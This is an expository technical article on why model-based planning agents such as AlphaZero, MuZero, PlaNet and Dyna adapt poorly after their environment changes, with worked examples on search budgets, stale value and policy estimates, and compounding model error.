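# Why Model-Based Planning Agents Adapt Poorly When the Environment Changes After Training, and What Search Budget Does to the Failure

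## Planning with learned parts, and what a change in the world makes wrong

A model-based planning agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by simulating their consequences. Chess and Go programs work this way, and so do many controllers for robots and vehicles. No program can simulate every possible future, so most of these agents also rely on estimates, learned in training, of how good a situation is and which actions usually turn out well there. Problems arise when the world changes after training. *Change of Plans! Adaptive AlphaZero Planning Methods for Novel Test Environments* (Tamassia, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that encounters a chair someone has moved. How the robot fails depends on which parts of the agent are still based on the apartment's old layout.

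### States, values and models

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (a position on a board, a car's place in a city), a set of actions, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. A discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t.

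Suppose a self-driving car earns a reward of 1 when it arrives home. Its usual route over a bridge takes ten steps, and a ring road takes twenty. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) use a discount factor of γ = 0.95 in their experiments in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*. With that discount factor, the bridge route is worth about 0.60 and the ring road about 0.36.

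A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in general a probability for each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The value of an action is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

This second equation ties each state's value to the values of the states that follow it. A change at one spot therefore alters the correct value of every state whose best route ran through it, including distant ones.

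A planning agent has up to three parts that can go out of date. The transition model predicts the next state, and often the reward, after an action. The value estimate is a learned prediction of V. The prior policy is a learned set of action probabilities that steers the search towards moves that were good in training.

A planning agent's transition model can be supplied or learned. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules of each game as a perfect simulator, and it learned only the values and the policy, by playing against itself. Its successor, MuZero, also learns the model. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained that model to predict rewards, values and good moves, without requiring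 its internal states to match the real states of the game. A person can't easily correct MuZero's model by hand, because no particular number in it stands for a particular feature of the game.

### Planning at the moment of choice and planning in advance

AlphaZero and MuZero search before every move. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues call this decision-time planning in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They contrast it with background planning, which trains a policy on experience simulated by the model. Dyna, an architecture from 1990, is the classic background planner. The Dreamer agents, which train a policy on sequences generated by a neural network, are a modern example.

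After the environment changes, correcting a decision-time planner's model can affect its very next action. A background planner given the same correction acts as before until enough new simulated experience has changed its policy. Hamrick and colleagues accordingly describe decision-time planning as quick to adapt to new scenarios, and background planning as brittle in situations outside its training experience.

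Many agents use search both to train their networks and to choose actions. AlphaZero's searches during training produce the targets its network learns from, and the network then guides later searches. So a search run after the environment changes still relies on what earlier searches found in the old environment.

### One iteration of AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of simulated futures one node at a time. The root is the present state. Every other node stands for a sequence of actions from the root, so a street corner the car can reach in several ways may appear as several nodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each iteration, or simulation, into four phases: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

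Selection starts at the root and moves down the existing tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest PUCT score (the letters stand for "predictor" and "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"):

PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the mean value found so far below action a, and P(a | s) is the probability that the prior policy assigns to a. N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, a) is the number of those visits that continued through a. The exploration constant C sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When C = 0, the second term vanishes and the prior policy has no effect. The search then greedily picks the action with the highest current value, which builds deep, narrow trees. Schrittwieser and colleagues used a coefficient that starts near 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits.

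Suppose the car is at a junction, C is 1, and the prior policy gives the bridge road 0.8 and the ring road 0.2. The root has 16 visits: one from its own first evaluation, 12 through the bridge road and 3 through the ring road. The mean values are 0.60 for the bridge road and 0.36 for the ring road. Under the formula, the bridge road scores 0.60 + 0.8 × 4/13, or about 0.85, and the ring road scores 0.36 + 0.2 × 4/4, or 0.56. If the means did not change, the search would send 36 more simulations down the bridge road before trying the ring road a fourth time, which is sensible if the city has not changed.

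UCT, an older rule, has no prior policy and uses C · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) as its second term. It spreads visits more evenly, but it still depends on a learned network if one supplies the values.

Expansion begins when selection reaches an action that the tree does not yet contain. The transition model computes the resulting state, and the search adds a node for it. The network then evaluates that state, producing a value v and prior probabilities for later selections. If the game is over at that node, AlphaZero uses the true result instead of the network's estimate. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the network's policy output controls the breadth of the tree and its value output controls the depth.

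Backup carries the result to the root. For an action k steps above the new node, the simulation returns

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k v

and the search averages G into the action's running mean, Q. The rewards in this sum come from the model, while the last term comes from the value estimate. With γ = 0.95, an estimate ten steps down still enters at 60 per cent of its size. A long simulated path that meets no reward thus reports little except a discounted copy of what the network already predicted.

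Silver and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas a minimax search passes the largest errors to the root because it always backs up the best reply. This argument holds when the errors differ in direction, but a change in the world can push the estimates for a whole neighbourhood of states in the same direction, and averaging does not remove that shared error.

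When the iterations run out, the agent plays the action with the most visits at the root. The number of iterations is the planning budget. Hamrick and colleagues define it as the number of nodes apart from the root, which is nearly the same because each iteration normally adds one node. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, but in its chess matches it had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million per move. MuZero used 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Tamassia and Böhmer trained their maze agents with 64. With that budget, the 36 extra visits to the bridge road would take up more than half the iterations.

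### One cycle of model predictive control

Tree search suits problems with a modest number of distinct actions. For tasks where an action can take any value within a range, such as the torque a robot arm applies, engineers more often use model predictive control (MPC). The controller plans a short sequence of actions, executes only the first part, observes the result and plans again.

A clear example is PlaNet, which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced to control simulated robots from camera images. It searches for action sequences with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which repeatedly samples candidates and moves the sampling distribution towards the best of them. One cycle runs as follows.

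1. From past images and actions, the agent infers a belief about the current state.
2. It sets up a normal distribution over the next 12 actions, with mean zero and variance one.
3. It samples 1,000 action sequences, runs each through the learned model and adds up the predicted rewards.
4. It keeps the best 100 sequences and refits the mean and variance to them.
5. After ten rounds of sampling and refitting, it executes the mean of the first action. When the next image arrives, it resets the distribution and starts over.

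PlaNet's planning budget is the number of sequences it samples, which is 10,000 per decision, or 120,000 predicted steps. PlaNet has no policy or value network, and its planner ignores anything beyond the twelfth action. Hafner and colleagues suggest a value function for the time after this horizon as a possible improvement. Many later MPC agents have one, which can go out of date when the environment changes.

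The planner works the same way wherever the model comes from. Hafner and colleagues also ran it on the true simulator, with no training. It scored 825 on a finger-spinning task and 656 on a running task, compared with 700 and 662 for PlaNet, which plans with a learned model. The environment stayed the same in these tests, so the scores don't measure how well the learned model would work in a different one.

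### What goes stale when the bridge closes

Suppose the city now closes the bridge. This is a local change, since most streets still lead where they did. A part of the agent is stale if it was correct, or nearly correct, for the training environment but is wrong for the current one. Three situations are possible.

(a) The model is right, but the value estimate or the prior policy is stale. An example is a car whose navigator has an updated map but whose network learned on the old streets. Tamassia and Böhmer open with a similar example, in which the navigator is the planning model, the network was trained years earlier on traffic simulations, and the car detects too late that it must turn.

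(b) The model is stale, and the learned estimates are sound or absent. One example is a navigator that has an old map and finds its routes by search alone. PlaNet would be another, because it has no learned estimates.

(c) Both are stale, as when a navigator has an old map and is guided by a network trained on the same old streets. MuZero is ordinarily in this position after the dynamics change, because its training fits the model, values and policy to the same experience.

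The important difference between (a) and the other two is whether search can discover the change. With an updated map, every simulated drive that reaches the bridge stops at the barrier, so search can find the closure, though the budget may not be large enough to find it and outweigh the old estimates. With an old map, simulated cars still cross the bridge, and the planner would keep choosing it as the best way home even after ten thousand more simulations, because only driving on the real road can reveal the closure.

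Even after observing a change, an agent may not learn from it. A frozen model is a learned model whose parameters stay fixed during deployment. A car with a frozen model can stop at the barrier, turn round, and plan the same route the next day. Test-time adaptation is any change to the search, the estimates or the model during deployment in response to the changed environment.

How an agent handles forbidden moves shows how (a) and (c) differ in practice. AlphaZero gets the list of legal moves from its simulator at every node of the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero checks legality only at the root, where it can query the real environment. Deeper in the tree, it relies on its network having learned which moves never occur. A driver that planned like MuZero would rule out the bridge when standing in front of it, but would still plan to cross it when three streets away.

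A street closure changes the dynamics, because the same action now leads to a different state, while a new toll changes only the reward. Both make the old values wrong, but they need different repairs. PlaNet has a separate reward model, so its predictions of movement still hold when only the reward changes, and Hafner and colleagues list this possible transfer to other tasks among the advantages of learned dynamics. MuZero probably transfers less well, because its internal state had to preserve only what helped predict the old rewards, values and moves, and may have discarded details on which a new reward depends.

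Tamassia and Böhmer assume that the environment changes once, between training and testing, and then stays fixed. What the agent learns about a permanently closed bridge remains true. But when conditions keep changing, as traffic jams do, what the agent learned yesterday may be wrong today. A single-change test is therefore easier to pass than one with continuing change.

### A blocked path and a new shortcut

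A change can also make the world better, and an agent may find that harder to notice than a closure. The standard demonstration uses Dyna, the architecture Richard Sutton presented in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990). His short companion paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, summarises two experiments in which a maze changes while the agent is running through it.

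After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its model and its values, then takes several simulated steps in the model and learns from those in the same way. Sutton compared three versions, each with ten simulated steps for every real one. Dyna-AHC (for "adaptive heuristic critic") stores its policy separately from its state values. Dyna-Q stores a single table of action values. Dyna-Q+ adds an exploration bonus to Dyna-Q. The agents moved through a grid, and each time they reached the goal they earned a reward of 1 and returned to the start.

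In the blocking experiment, a short path was open for the first 1,000 steps. Then a barrier closed it and a longer path opened elsewhere. Sutton ran the agents for another 2,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 runs. Both Dyna-Q versions reliably found the new path after about 800 steps, while Dyna-AHC earned almost no further reward.

In the shortcut experiment, the agents had 3,000 steps to learn a long path, and then a shorter one opened while the long one stayed open. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shorter path, and the other two agents went on collecting reward at their old rate.

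The asymmetry arises because the model determines where the agent goes, and therefore which errors it can discover. After the blocking, the model was too optimistic. It predicted a passage where there was now a wall, so the agent planned to use the passage, went there, and found the wall. After the opening, the model was too pessimistic. It still showed a wall at the shortcut, so no plan led the agent there to discover the error. Similarly, a driver with the old map learns of the closed bridge on the first trip home, but could drive for years without learning of a new tunnel. For the agent, more planning made matters worse, because each simulated step reinforced the long path and made a chance visit to the opening less likely.

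Dyna-AHC's failure shows that discovering a change is not enough to adapt to it. Dyna-AHC also ran into the barrier and updated its model from experience. Since plain Dyna-Q recovered without any bonus, the likely cause is that Dyna-AHC stored what it had learned in a separate policy, which a thousand steps of success had strengthened. The experiment was not designed to isolate that cause.

Dyna-Q+ gets round the pessimism by paying the agent, in simulation, to doubt its model. For each state and action it records n, the number of time steps since it last tried that action there in reality. Its updates then treat the reward as

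r + ε √n

with ε a small constant. An action untried for 2,500 steps carries a bonus of 50ε, against 10ε after 100 steps. Because the bonus enters the planning updates, it spreads backwards through the value table like any other reward, and can draw the agent across the maze to test a wall it has not touched for a long time. Sutton also let the agent simulate actions it had never tried, on the starting assumption that they earned nothing and left it where it was.

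This extra exploration can reduce reward. Dyna-Q+ collected slightly less reward than plain Dyna-Q over the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut experiment, and Sutton notes that it must eventually fall behind in a world that never changes. The right ε depends on how often the world changes, which the agent does not know, and he suggested that a second learning process might tune it. Dayan and Sejnowski later derived exploration bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, and compared the result with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

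All these agents stored what they learned in small tables and could visit every square, so the 800 steps don't indicate how long a large network would need. The reason for the asymmetry still applies if the agent must discover the change through its own travels. A navigator whose updated map already shows the tunnel needs no bonus for exploring, because it can try the tunnel in simulation, provided that the old value estimates and the old prior policy let the search reach it.

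## How outdated value and policy estimates survive a search that uses a correct model

A correct model does not by itself correct the value and policy estimates that guide the search. Tamassia and Böhmer give the example of an agent in front of a closed door that was open during training. The network gives this position a high value v because the goal used to be a few steps further on. The search selects "forward", and the simulator correctly returns the same position and a reward of zero. The search then adds a node for this result, and the network values it at v again because its input is the same as before.

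Backup then sends γv to the root. The closure changes only the transition, while backup carries only rewards and leaf estimates, which have not changed. The estimate therefore falls only by the discount for a step that made no progress.

### What discounting alone achieves at a closed door

A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Assume that bumping carries no penalty, that the only reward is at the goal, and that the search chooses "forward" at every node. The k-th simulation then ends k bumps deep and returns γ^k · v.

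If a planner followed only this path and scored only its end, its estimate would fall below half its original value once γ^k dropped below 0.5. With γ = 0.95, that takes 14 bumps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5). Tamassia derives the same decay for an agent that walks some distance before reaching the obstacle, and uses it as the basis of a test for change.

MCTS, however, averages the new return with all the earlier, higher ones. After n bumps, the value of "forward" at the root is

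Q = (v / n) · (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ) = v · γ(1 − γⁿ) / (n(1 − γ))

For n = 30 this gives 0.95 × 0.785 / 1.5, or 0.497 of the original estimate. For n = 29 it is still 0.507.

| Consecutive bumps | Latest return, as a share of v | Average of all returns, as a share of v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

With a budget of 32, the search would have two simulations left for everything else. Since the agent plays the most visited action, it would walk into the real door. Another action would need at least 31 visits to be chosen, so the search would need a budget of at least 61.

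Greater distance from the door makes this worse. If the agent starts ten steps away, the first ten simulations along the path encounter no change and return the full old value. The average at the root then falls below half that value only after 55 simulations, which is most of a budget of 64.

The result also depends heavily on the discount factor and the penalty for a bump. With γ = 0.99, halving the estimate takes 69 bumps on a single path and 158 with averaging. With no discounting, the estimate never falls. But if v is 0.6 and each bump carries a penalty of 0.1, four bumps halve the average.

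An agent can also detect a collision from a change in the state. Tamassia tested a simulated car whose speed dropped to zero in a collision. An extra penalty for detected obstacles helped less there than in the grid mazes, probably because the network already gave a low value to a stopped car. The closed door is therefore a hard case, because the failed action brings no penalty and doesn't change the network's input.

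### Why stepping aside is not enough

A search can stop choosing the door well before the average value for bumping into it has halved. Suppose the neighbouring cell has the old value γv, because it was one step further from the goal. The estimated value of stepping there is then γ²v, or about 0.90v. The average for bumping drops below that at the fourth bump, so a greedy search would soon try the side step.

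The neighbouring cell's value is also out of date, as is the value of the cell beyond it, because all of these values assume a route through the door. A simulated path of k steps that ends d steps from the door returns γ^(k+d) · v, so each step away from the door discounts the return twice, once for the step itself and once for the lower estimate where it ends. If the new opening is seven steps along the wall, as it can be in a maze eight cells wide, a path to the cell in front of it returns γ¹⁴v, or 0.49v. Paths to cells closer to the door return more, even though none of those cells has a way through the wall.

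With four possible moves, a search that always expands the leaf with the highest return would expand all 5,461 sequences of six or fewer actions before it looked past that seventh cell. MCTS does not follow this order exactly, because it chooses by averages, but it also treats each sequence of actions as a separate node. It can therefore use its budget on thousands of paths through the same few cells. A search that recognised repeated cells would have at most 64 cells to consider in such a maze.

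Tamassia and Böhmer ran a greedy search with a budget of 512 nodes from a position behind a relocated opening. Unless they blocked paths that returned to an earlier state, the search kept planning towards the old exit and never explored past the wall. In another maze, Tamassia found that after 128 expansions the search still strongly overestimated the value of the cells leading into a dead end.

Researchers in real-time heuristic search have studied such regions for decades. Their agents must move after a fixed amount of computation, guided by a heuristic h(s), which estimates the remaining cost from state s to the goal. If the only reward is 1 at the goal and all steps have equal cost, a state at distance d from the goal has value γ^d. An outdated value that is too high therefore corresponds to a heuristic that is too low.

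A heuristic depression is a bounded region where the heuristic is too low compared with its values at the border. Hernández and Baier (2014), in *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, give a definition that takes account of the cost of getting out. A connected set of states D is a cost-sensitive heuristic depression if, for every state s in D and every state s′ just outside it,

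h(s) < k(s, s′) + h(s′)

where k(s, s′) is the cost of the cheapest path from s to s′ that stays in D until its last step. In terms of values, with a cost of 1 per step, the condition is V(s) > γ^k(s,s′) · V(s′). Every way out looks worse than the present position, and that is how the cells around the closed door appear to the old network.

The classic algorithm for such problems, Learning Real-Time A* (LRTA*), looks at the neighbouring states, raises the heuristic of the current state if the neighbours show it to be too low, and moves to the most promising one. To leave a depression, the agent has to raise the heuristic of the states inside until the border looks at least as good. Hernández and Baier trace an example on a small grid where a wall separates the agent from a goal two cells away. On its seventh move the agent is one step from the way out, but it then turns back. It takes 26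 moves in total, although a route of six moves exists.

In that example, the agent visits each cell of the depression two or three times, so the total number of visits grows in proportion to the region's size. In the worst case, the number of visits to each state also grows with the number of states, so the total grows with the square of the number of states. Under certain restrictions on the state space and the heuristic, *Scrubbing During Learning in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Sturtevant and Bulitko, 2016) proves that even at best, the number of steps LRTA* takes to reach the goal must grow faster than the number of states, so the agent revisits states repeatedly. An earlier version, Sturtevant and Bulitko's *Reaching the Goal in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, states that the result assumes sufficiently poor tie-breaking, and the proof does not extend to more complex algorithms, although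 in experiments those algorithms behaved much as the result describes.

Looking further ahead helps a good deal. Hernández and Baier ran a related algorithm, RTAA*, on twelve maps from computer games, with 500 random problems on each. The agent started by assuming there were no obstacles, much like a network trained in an empty room. The average solution cost fell from about 1,146,000 with one expansion per planning episode to about 7,700 with a limit of 512. They also had the agent prefer states whose heuristic had risen little or not at all, because a state whose heuristic has risen must have been inside a depression. When there was little time to plan, this reduced costs by as much as a factor of ten.

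These agents have one advantage over an AlphaZero agent with a fixed network: they store every correction they make. The AlphaZero agent's corrections exist only in its search tree, so if it discards the tree after each move, it starts the next search with the old values. If it also plans deterministically, it will choose the same action whenever it returns to the same cell, and may move back and forth in front of the door forever.

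### The prior policy's separate pull

Even if the search had the right values, an outdated prior policy could still mislead it. The PUCT rule gives each action a bonus in proportion to its prior probability, and Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what this bonus does to the search as a whole. They showed that the shares of visits at a node approximate the solution of an optimisation problem:

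π̄ = arg max over y of [ Σₐ Q(s, a) · y(a) − λ_N · KL(P, y) ]

λ_N = C · √N / (|A| + N)

Here y ranges over all ways of dividing the visits between the actions, P is the prior policy, N is the number of visits so far and |A| is the number of actions. The first term is larger when more of the visits go to actions with high values. The second term penalises departures from the prior. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a)), which is zero when y equals P and grows without limit as the share of visits to an action with high prior probability approaches zero. The factor λ_N sets the strength of the penalty. Once N is well above |A|, λ_N shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so quadrupling the visits roughly halves it.

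The solution is π̄(a) = λ_N · P(a) / (α − Q(s, a)), where α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Grill and colleagues proved that each simulation goes to an action whose current share of visits is no larger than its share in π̄, so the visit shares keep tracking π̄.

In the example of the car at the junction, suppose the search already has the right values, with the ring road's 0.1 higher than the bridge road's, but the old prior gives the bridge road a probability of 0.95. With C = 1 and two actions, the formula gives the following results.

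| Visits N | Pull λ_N | Share of visits for the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.222 | 9% |
| 64 | 0.121 | 16% |
| 256 | 0.062 | 45% |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 71% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 85% |

The search needs about 320 visits before the ring road has received most of them. With any smaller budget, the car would drive towards the closed bridge even though its search gave that road a lower value. In practice, the values are also out of date at first, which delays the switch further.

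The effect of a given λ_N depends on how much the values differ. If the agent is 20 steps from a reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, a one-step detour lowers the value by only 0.018, and λ_N is still larger than that after 1,024 visits. Grill and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling all values in the tree to between 0 and 1, so that C does not have to match the size of the rewards.

An action with a very low prior probability may never be visited. With C = 1 and a prior probability of 0.01, its bonus before the first visit is 0.01 · √N. If its starting value is 0.2 below the leading action's, the search won't try it until N is at least 400. Grill and colleagues list this among the reasons why AlphaZero performs poorly with small budgets. Another reason they list is that after the search finds a good new leaf, the visit counts may take many more simulations to reflect it. In a changed environment,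 that leaf could be the first one beyond the detour.

Their remedy was to compute π̄ directly from the values and use it in place of the visit counts. On Ms. Pac-Man, this did much better than a scaled-down MuZero at 5 simulations per move, and the two performed comparably from about 24 simulations. However, the game did not change between training and testing. The remedy would let a discovery influence the agent's choice sooner, but because the prior P remains in the formula for π̄, an outdated prior would bias the choice as strongly as before.

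UCT does not favour the old policy. Grill and colleagues show that it solves a similar problem with a uniform prior, whose influence also weakens roughly as 1/√N. UCT still relies on the old value estimates, though, and as Tamassia and Böhmer point out, it cannot search as far ahead.

The value estimate does not lose influence on any comparable schedule. In the recursion that Tamassia and Böhmer give for the average, a node's own network estimate has a weight of 1/N, which also shrinks as visits accumulate. But the rest of the weight goes to the node's children, and each new child adds another estimate from the same network. More simulations therefore reduce the weight of any one outdated estimate while adding others, until the search reaches real rewards or goes so deep that discounting makes the estimates negligible.

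### What convergence guarantees, and how slowly it can come

With a correct model and enough simulations, a search that selects actions with UCT or PUCT recovers from outdated estimates. The value at the root converges to the optimal value as the number of visits goes to infinity, a result that Tamassia cites as part of the method's theoretical basis. An action's exploration bonus grows when its parent is visited but the action is not selected, so the search eventually tries it again. For PUCT, this requires C > 0 and a prior probability above zero for every action. A purely greedy search, with C = 0, is not guaranteed to retry the action.

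The guarantee puts no limit on how many simulations the search may need. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) analyzes this using regret, the total reward lost compared with choosing the best leaf every time. UCT's regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of simulations, but the phase before that can be extremely long.

Their example is a chain of D decisions, at each of which the agent can leave or continue. Leaving at the first decision earns a reward of (D − 1)/D, leaving at the second earns (D − 2)/D, and so on, while continuing to the end earns 1. With D = 20, the exits earn 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on. The best route therefore looks worse at every step until the last.

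For the search to continue along the chain from a given node, the exploration bonus must make up a difference of at least 1/D. Under PUCT, making m visits to the next node requires at least (m / cD)² visits to the current one, where c is the exploration constant times the prior probability of continuing. Each step back towards the root divides the required number of visits by cD and squares the result. Once m is large enough for the squaring to outweigh the division, the total grows doubly exponentially with the length of the chain.

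The extension to PUCT is recent. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the 2007 proofs, which did not hold as written for rewards between 0 and 1, and adapted the argument to AlphaZero's rule. They found that the number of simulations before the search first reaches the best reward is at least

2^(2^⌊D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD)⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With D = 20 and c = 2, the formula gives 2^256, or about 10^77. (The paper prints 2^2048 for this case, which does not follow from its own formula.) Trying every sequence of 20 binary choices would take about a million simulations. Plain UCT does worse still, with a bound that is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D.

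Orseau and Munos assume a prior that favours neither action. A prior trained to prefer the exits would slow the search further. Reducing the probability of going on from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the number of visits each step requires for a given m by 100. However, the bound does not apply to a search that avoids revisiting finished branches. The chain is a mild case in terms of reward, because an agent that takes the first exit still gets 95 per cent of the maximum, while an agent that stays at the closed door gets nothing.

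These worst-case results do not predict how search will perform on ordinary problems. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that such analyses do not explain why UCT succeeds in games such as Go with a limited number of simulations. The bound is also weak for short detours. A detour around a closed door resembles the chain because each step looks worse than staying put until the new opening comes into view. But for a chain of seven decisions, with C = 1 and an even prior, the formula gives a minimum of only 16 simulations. For a small maze, the closed-door calculation and the experiments are better guides than the theorem.

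Coquelin and Munos trace the slowness to the bonus, which is designed for repeated samples from one fixed distribution. The returns below a node change as the search below it changes, so the search can neglect a good branch for a very long time if it looked poor at first. They propose a larger bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, and prove that it avoids the extreme worst case. With this bonus, however, the search divides its visits almost evenly near the root for a time that is exponential in the depth, even when one branch is plainly better.

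## How search goes wrong when the transition model itself is outdated

When the transition model is outdated, even a perfect search can choose the wrong plan, because it compares plans by the outcomes the model predicts. If the agent has no learned values or policy, those predictions are its only basis for comparison. The model's errors therefore matter only if they change how the plans rank. An error that lowers every plan's score by the same amount, however large, leaves the choice unchanged.

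### A small error that reverses two plans

Suppose the car can drive home through the city centre in ten steps or take a bypass in fourteen. Arriving earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. In the model, neither route ever causes trouble, so the centre is worth 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and the bypass is worth 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49.

Since training, roadworks have spread through the centre. On each step there, the car now has a 3 per cent chance of getting stuck for good and earning nothing. The planner still chooses the central route, although its true value is now (0.95 × 0.97)¹⁰, or 0.44, which is less than the bypass offers.

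| Route | Value in the old model | True value, roadworks in the centre only | True value, roadworks on both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, 10 steps | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Bypass, 14 steps | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The model predicts each step in the centre correctly 97 times in 100, but an error of just over 2 per cent per step is enough to reverse the order. If the roadworks also reached the bypass, the model would be wrong about more streets, but the planner would choose correctly again.

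*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from simulated control tasks whose dynamics changed after training, in which the frozen model predicted a higher score for the plan that did worse when executed.

A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can plan with it. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel, which predicts a compact internal representation of the next camera image. Their one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The task was to steer a point through a door between two rooms. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions succeeded more often. For distant goals, the two most accurate versions finished farther from the goal than an agent acting at random, and planning worked best with the least accurate version, by a wide margin. Singh used one task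 and a single training seed, so the result shows only that higher accuracy does not guarantee better planning.

### How one-step errors compound

To simulate a plan, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next one. From the second step on, the model predicts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard bound for this. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step when it starts from a correct state. Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one predicted step can stretch the distance between two starting states. After each step, the total error is at most L times the previous error plus a new error of ε. After K steps it is therefore at most

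ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

Suppose a robot's model is off by up to 5 millimetres per step, and the robot plans 12 steps ahead, the horizon PlaNet uses. Let L be the largest factor by which the dynamics can multiply the distance between two nearby states in one step. If L is 1, the predicted final position can be off by up to 60 millimetres. If L is 0.9, the limit is 36 millimetres, because the dynamics pull nearby states together, so earlier errors shrink. The limit rises to 107 millimetres if L is 1.1, and to almost 1.3 metres if L is 1.5. L is above 1 in tasks like balancing a pole, where small deviations grow.

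These are upper limits, because errors that point in different directions partly cancel and the simulated path stays closer to the real one. But a change in the world often produces errors that all point the same way. A robot with a worn wheel moves less than the model predicts on every step, so the prediction error after 12 steps would be close to 12 times the one-step error.

Model predictive control starts each new plan from an observed state, which stops prediction errors from building up over a whole episode. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested this with a planner that simulated five steps ahead. The planner succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes when it saw only the first observation and then continued from its own predictions, and in 30 per cent when it replanned from a fresh observation after every control step. The paper attributes the small gain to the short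 simulation, because the planner still had to compare the simulation's end with a distant target. Replanning corrects the starting state but doesn't update the model, so the robot with the worn wheel would start its next plan from the right place and fall short again.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma relates errors in a model to errors in value. Kearns and Singh introduced it in work on exploration, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) restates and improves it. The lemma compares two Markov decision processes, here the real environment and the model, under the same policy. Both have the same states, actions and discount factor, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

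Two numbers describe the model's error. ε_R is the largest difference in expected reward in any state. ε_T is the largest difference in transition probabilities from any state, found by adding up |P − P̂| over all possible next states, where P̂ is the model's probability. It can range from 0 to 2. If V is the policy's true value and V̂ its value in the model, then for every state

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

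The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count, or 20 for γ = 0.95. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error from wrong transitions grows with the square of this horizon, so it is more serious than the error from wrong rewards. A wrong transition puts the agent in a different state, which may change every later reward, while a wrong reward affects only one step.

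In the roadworks example, the model assigns 0.03 too much probability to the next street and 0.03 too little to getting stuck, so ε_T is 0.06. The lemma's upper bound on the error is then 11.4, when the highest possible value is 20. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 297, although no value can exceed 100.

Lobel and Parr trace this excess to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace the same amount of probability afresh at every step. Over a long horizon, the misplaced probability adds up to more than the whole. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, which gives

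|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For ε_T = 0.06, this bound allows an error of 7.3 when γ is 0.95 and 75 when γ is 0.99. Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bound, so no smaller one can hold in general. In the true environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, it has a probability of ε_T/2 at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward. The probability of staying acts as a second discount factor, just as the roadworks multiplied 0.95 by 0.97.

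So far the policy has been fixed, but a planner chooses the policy that has the highest estimated value in the model. The resulting loss can be twice the bound, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. With roadworks only in the centre, the estimate is correct for the bypass but 0.16 too high for the central route, so the car takes the central route and loses 0.05.

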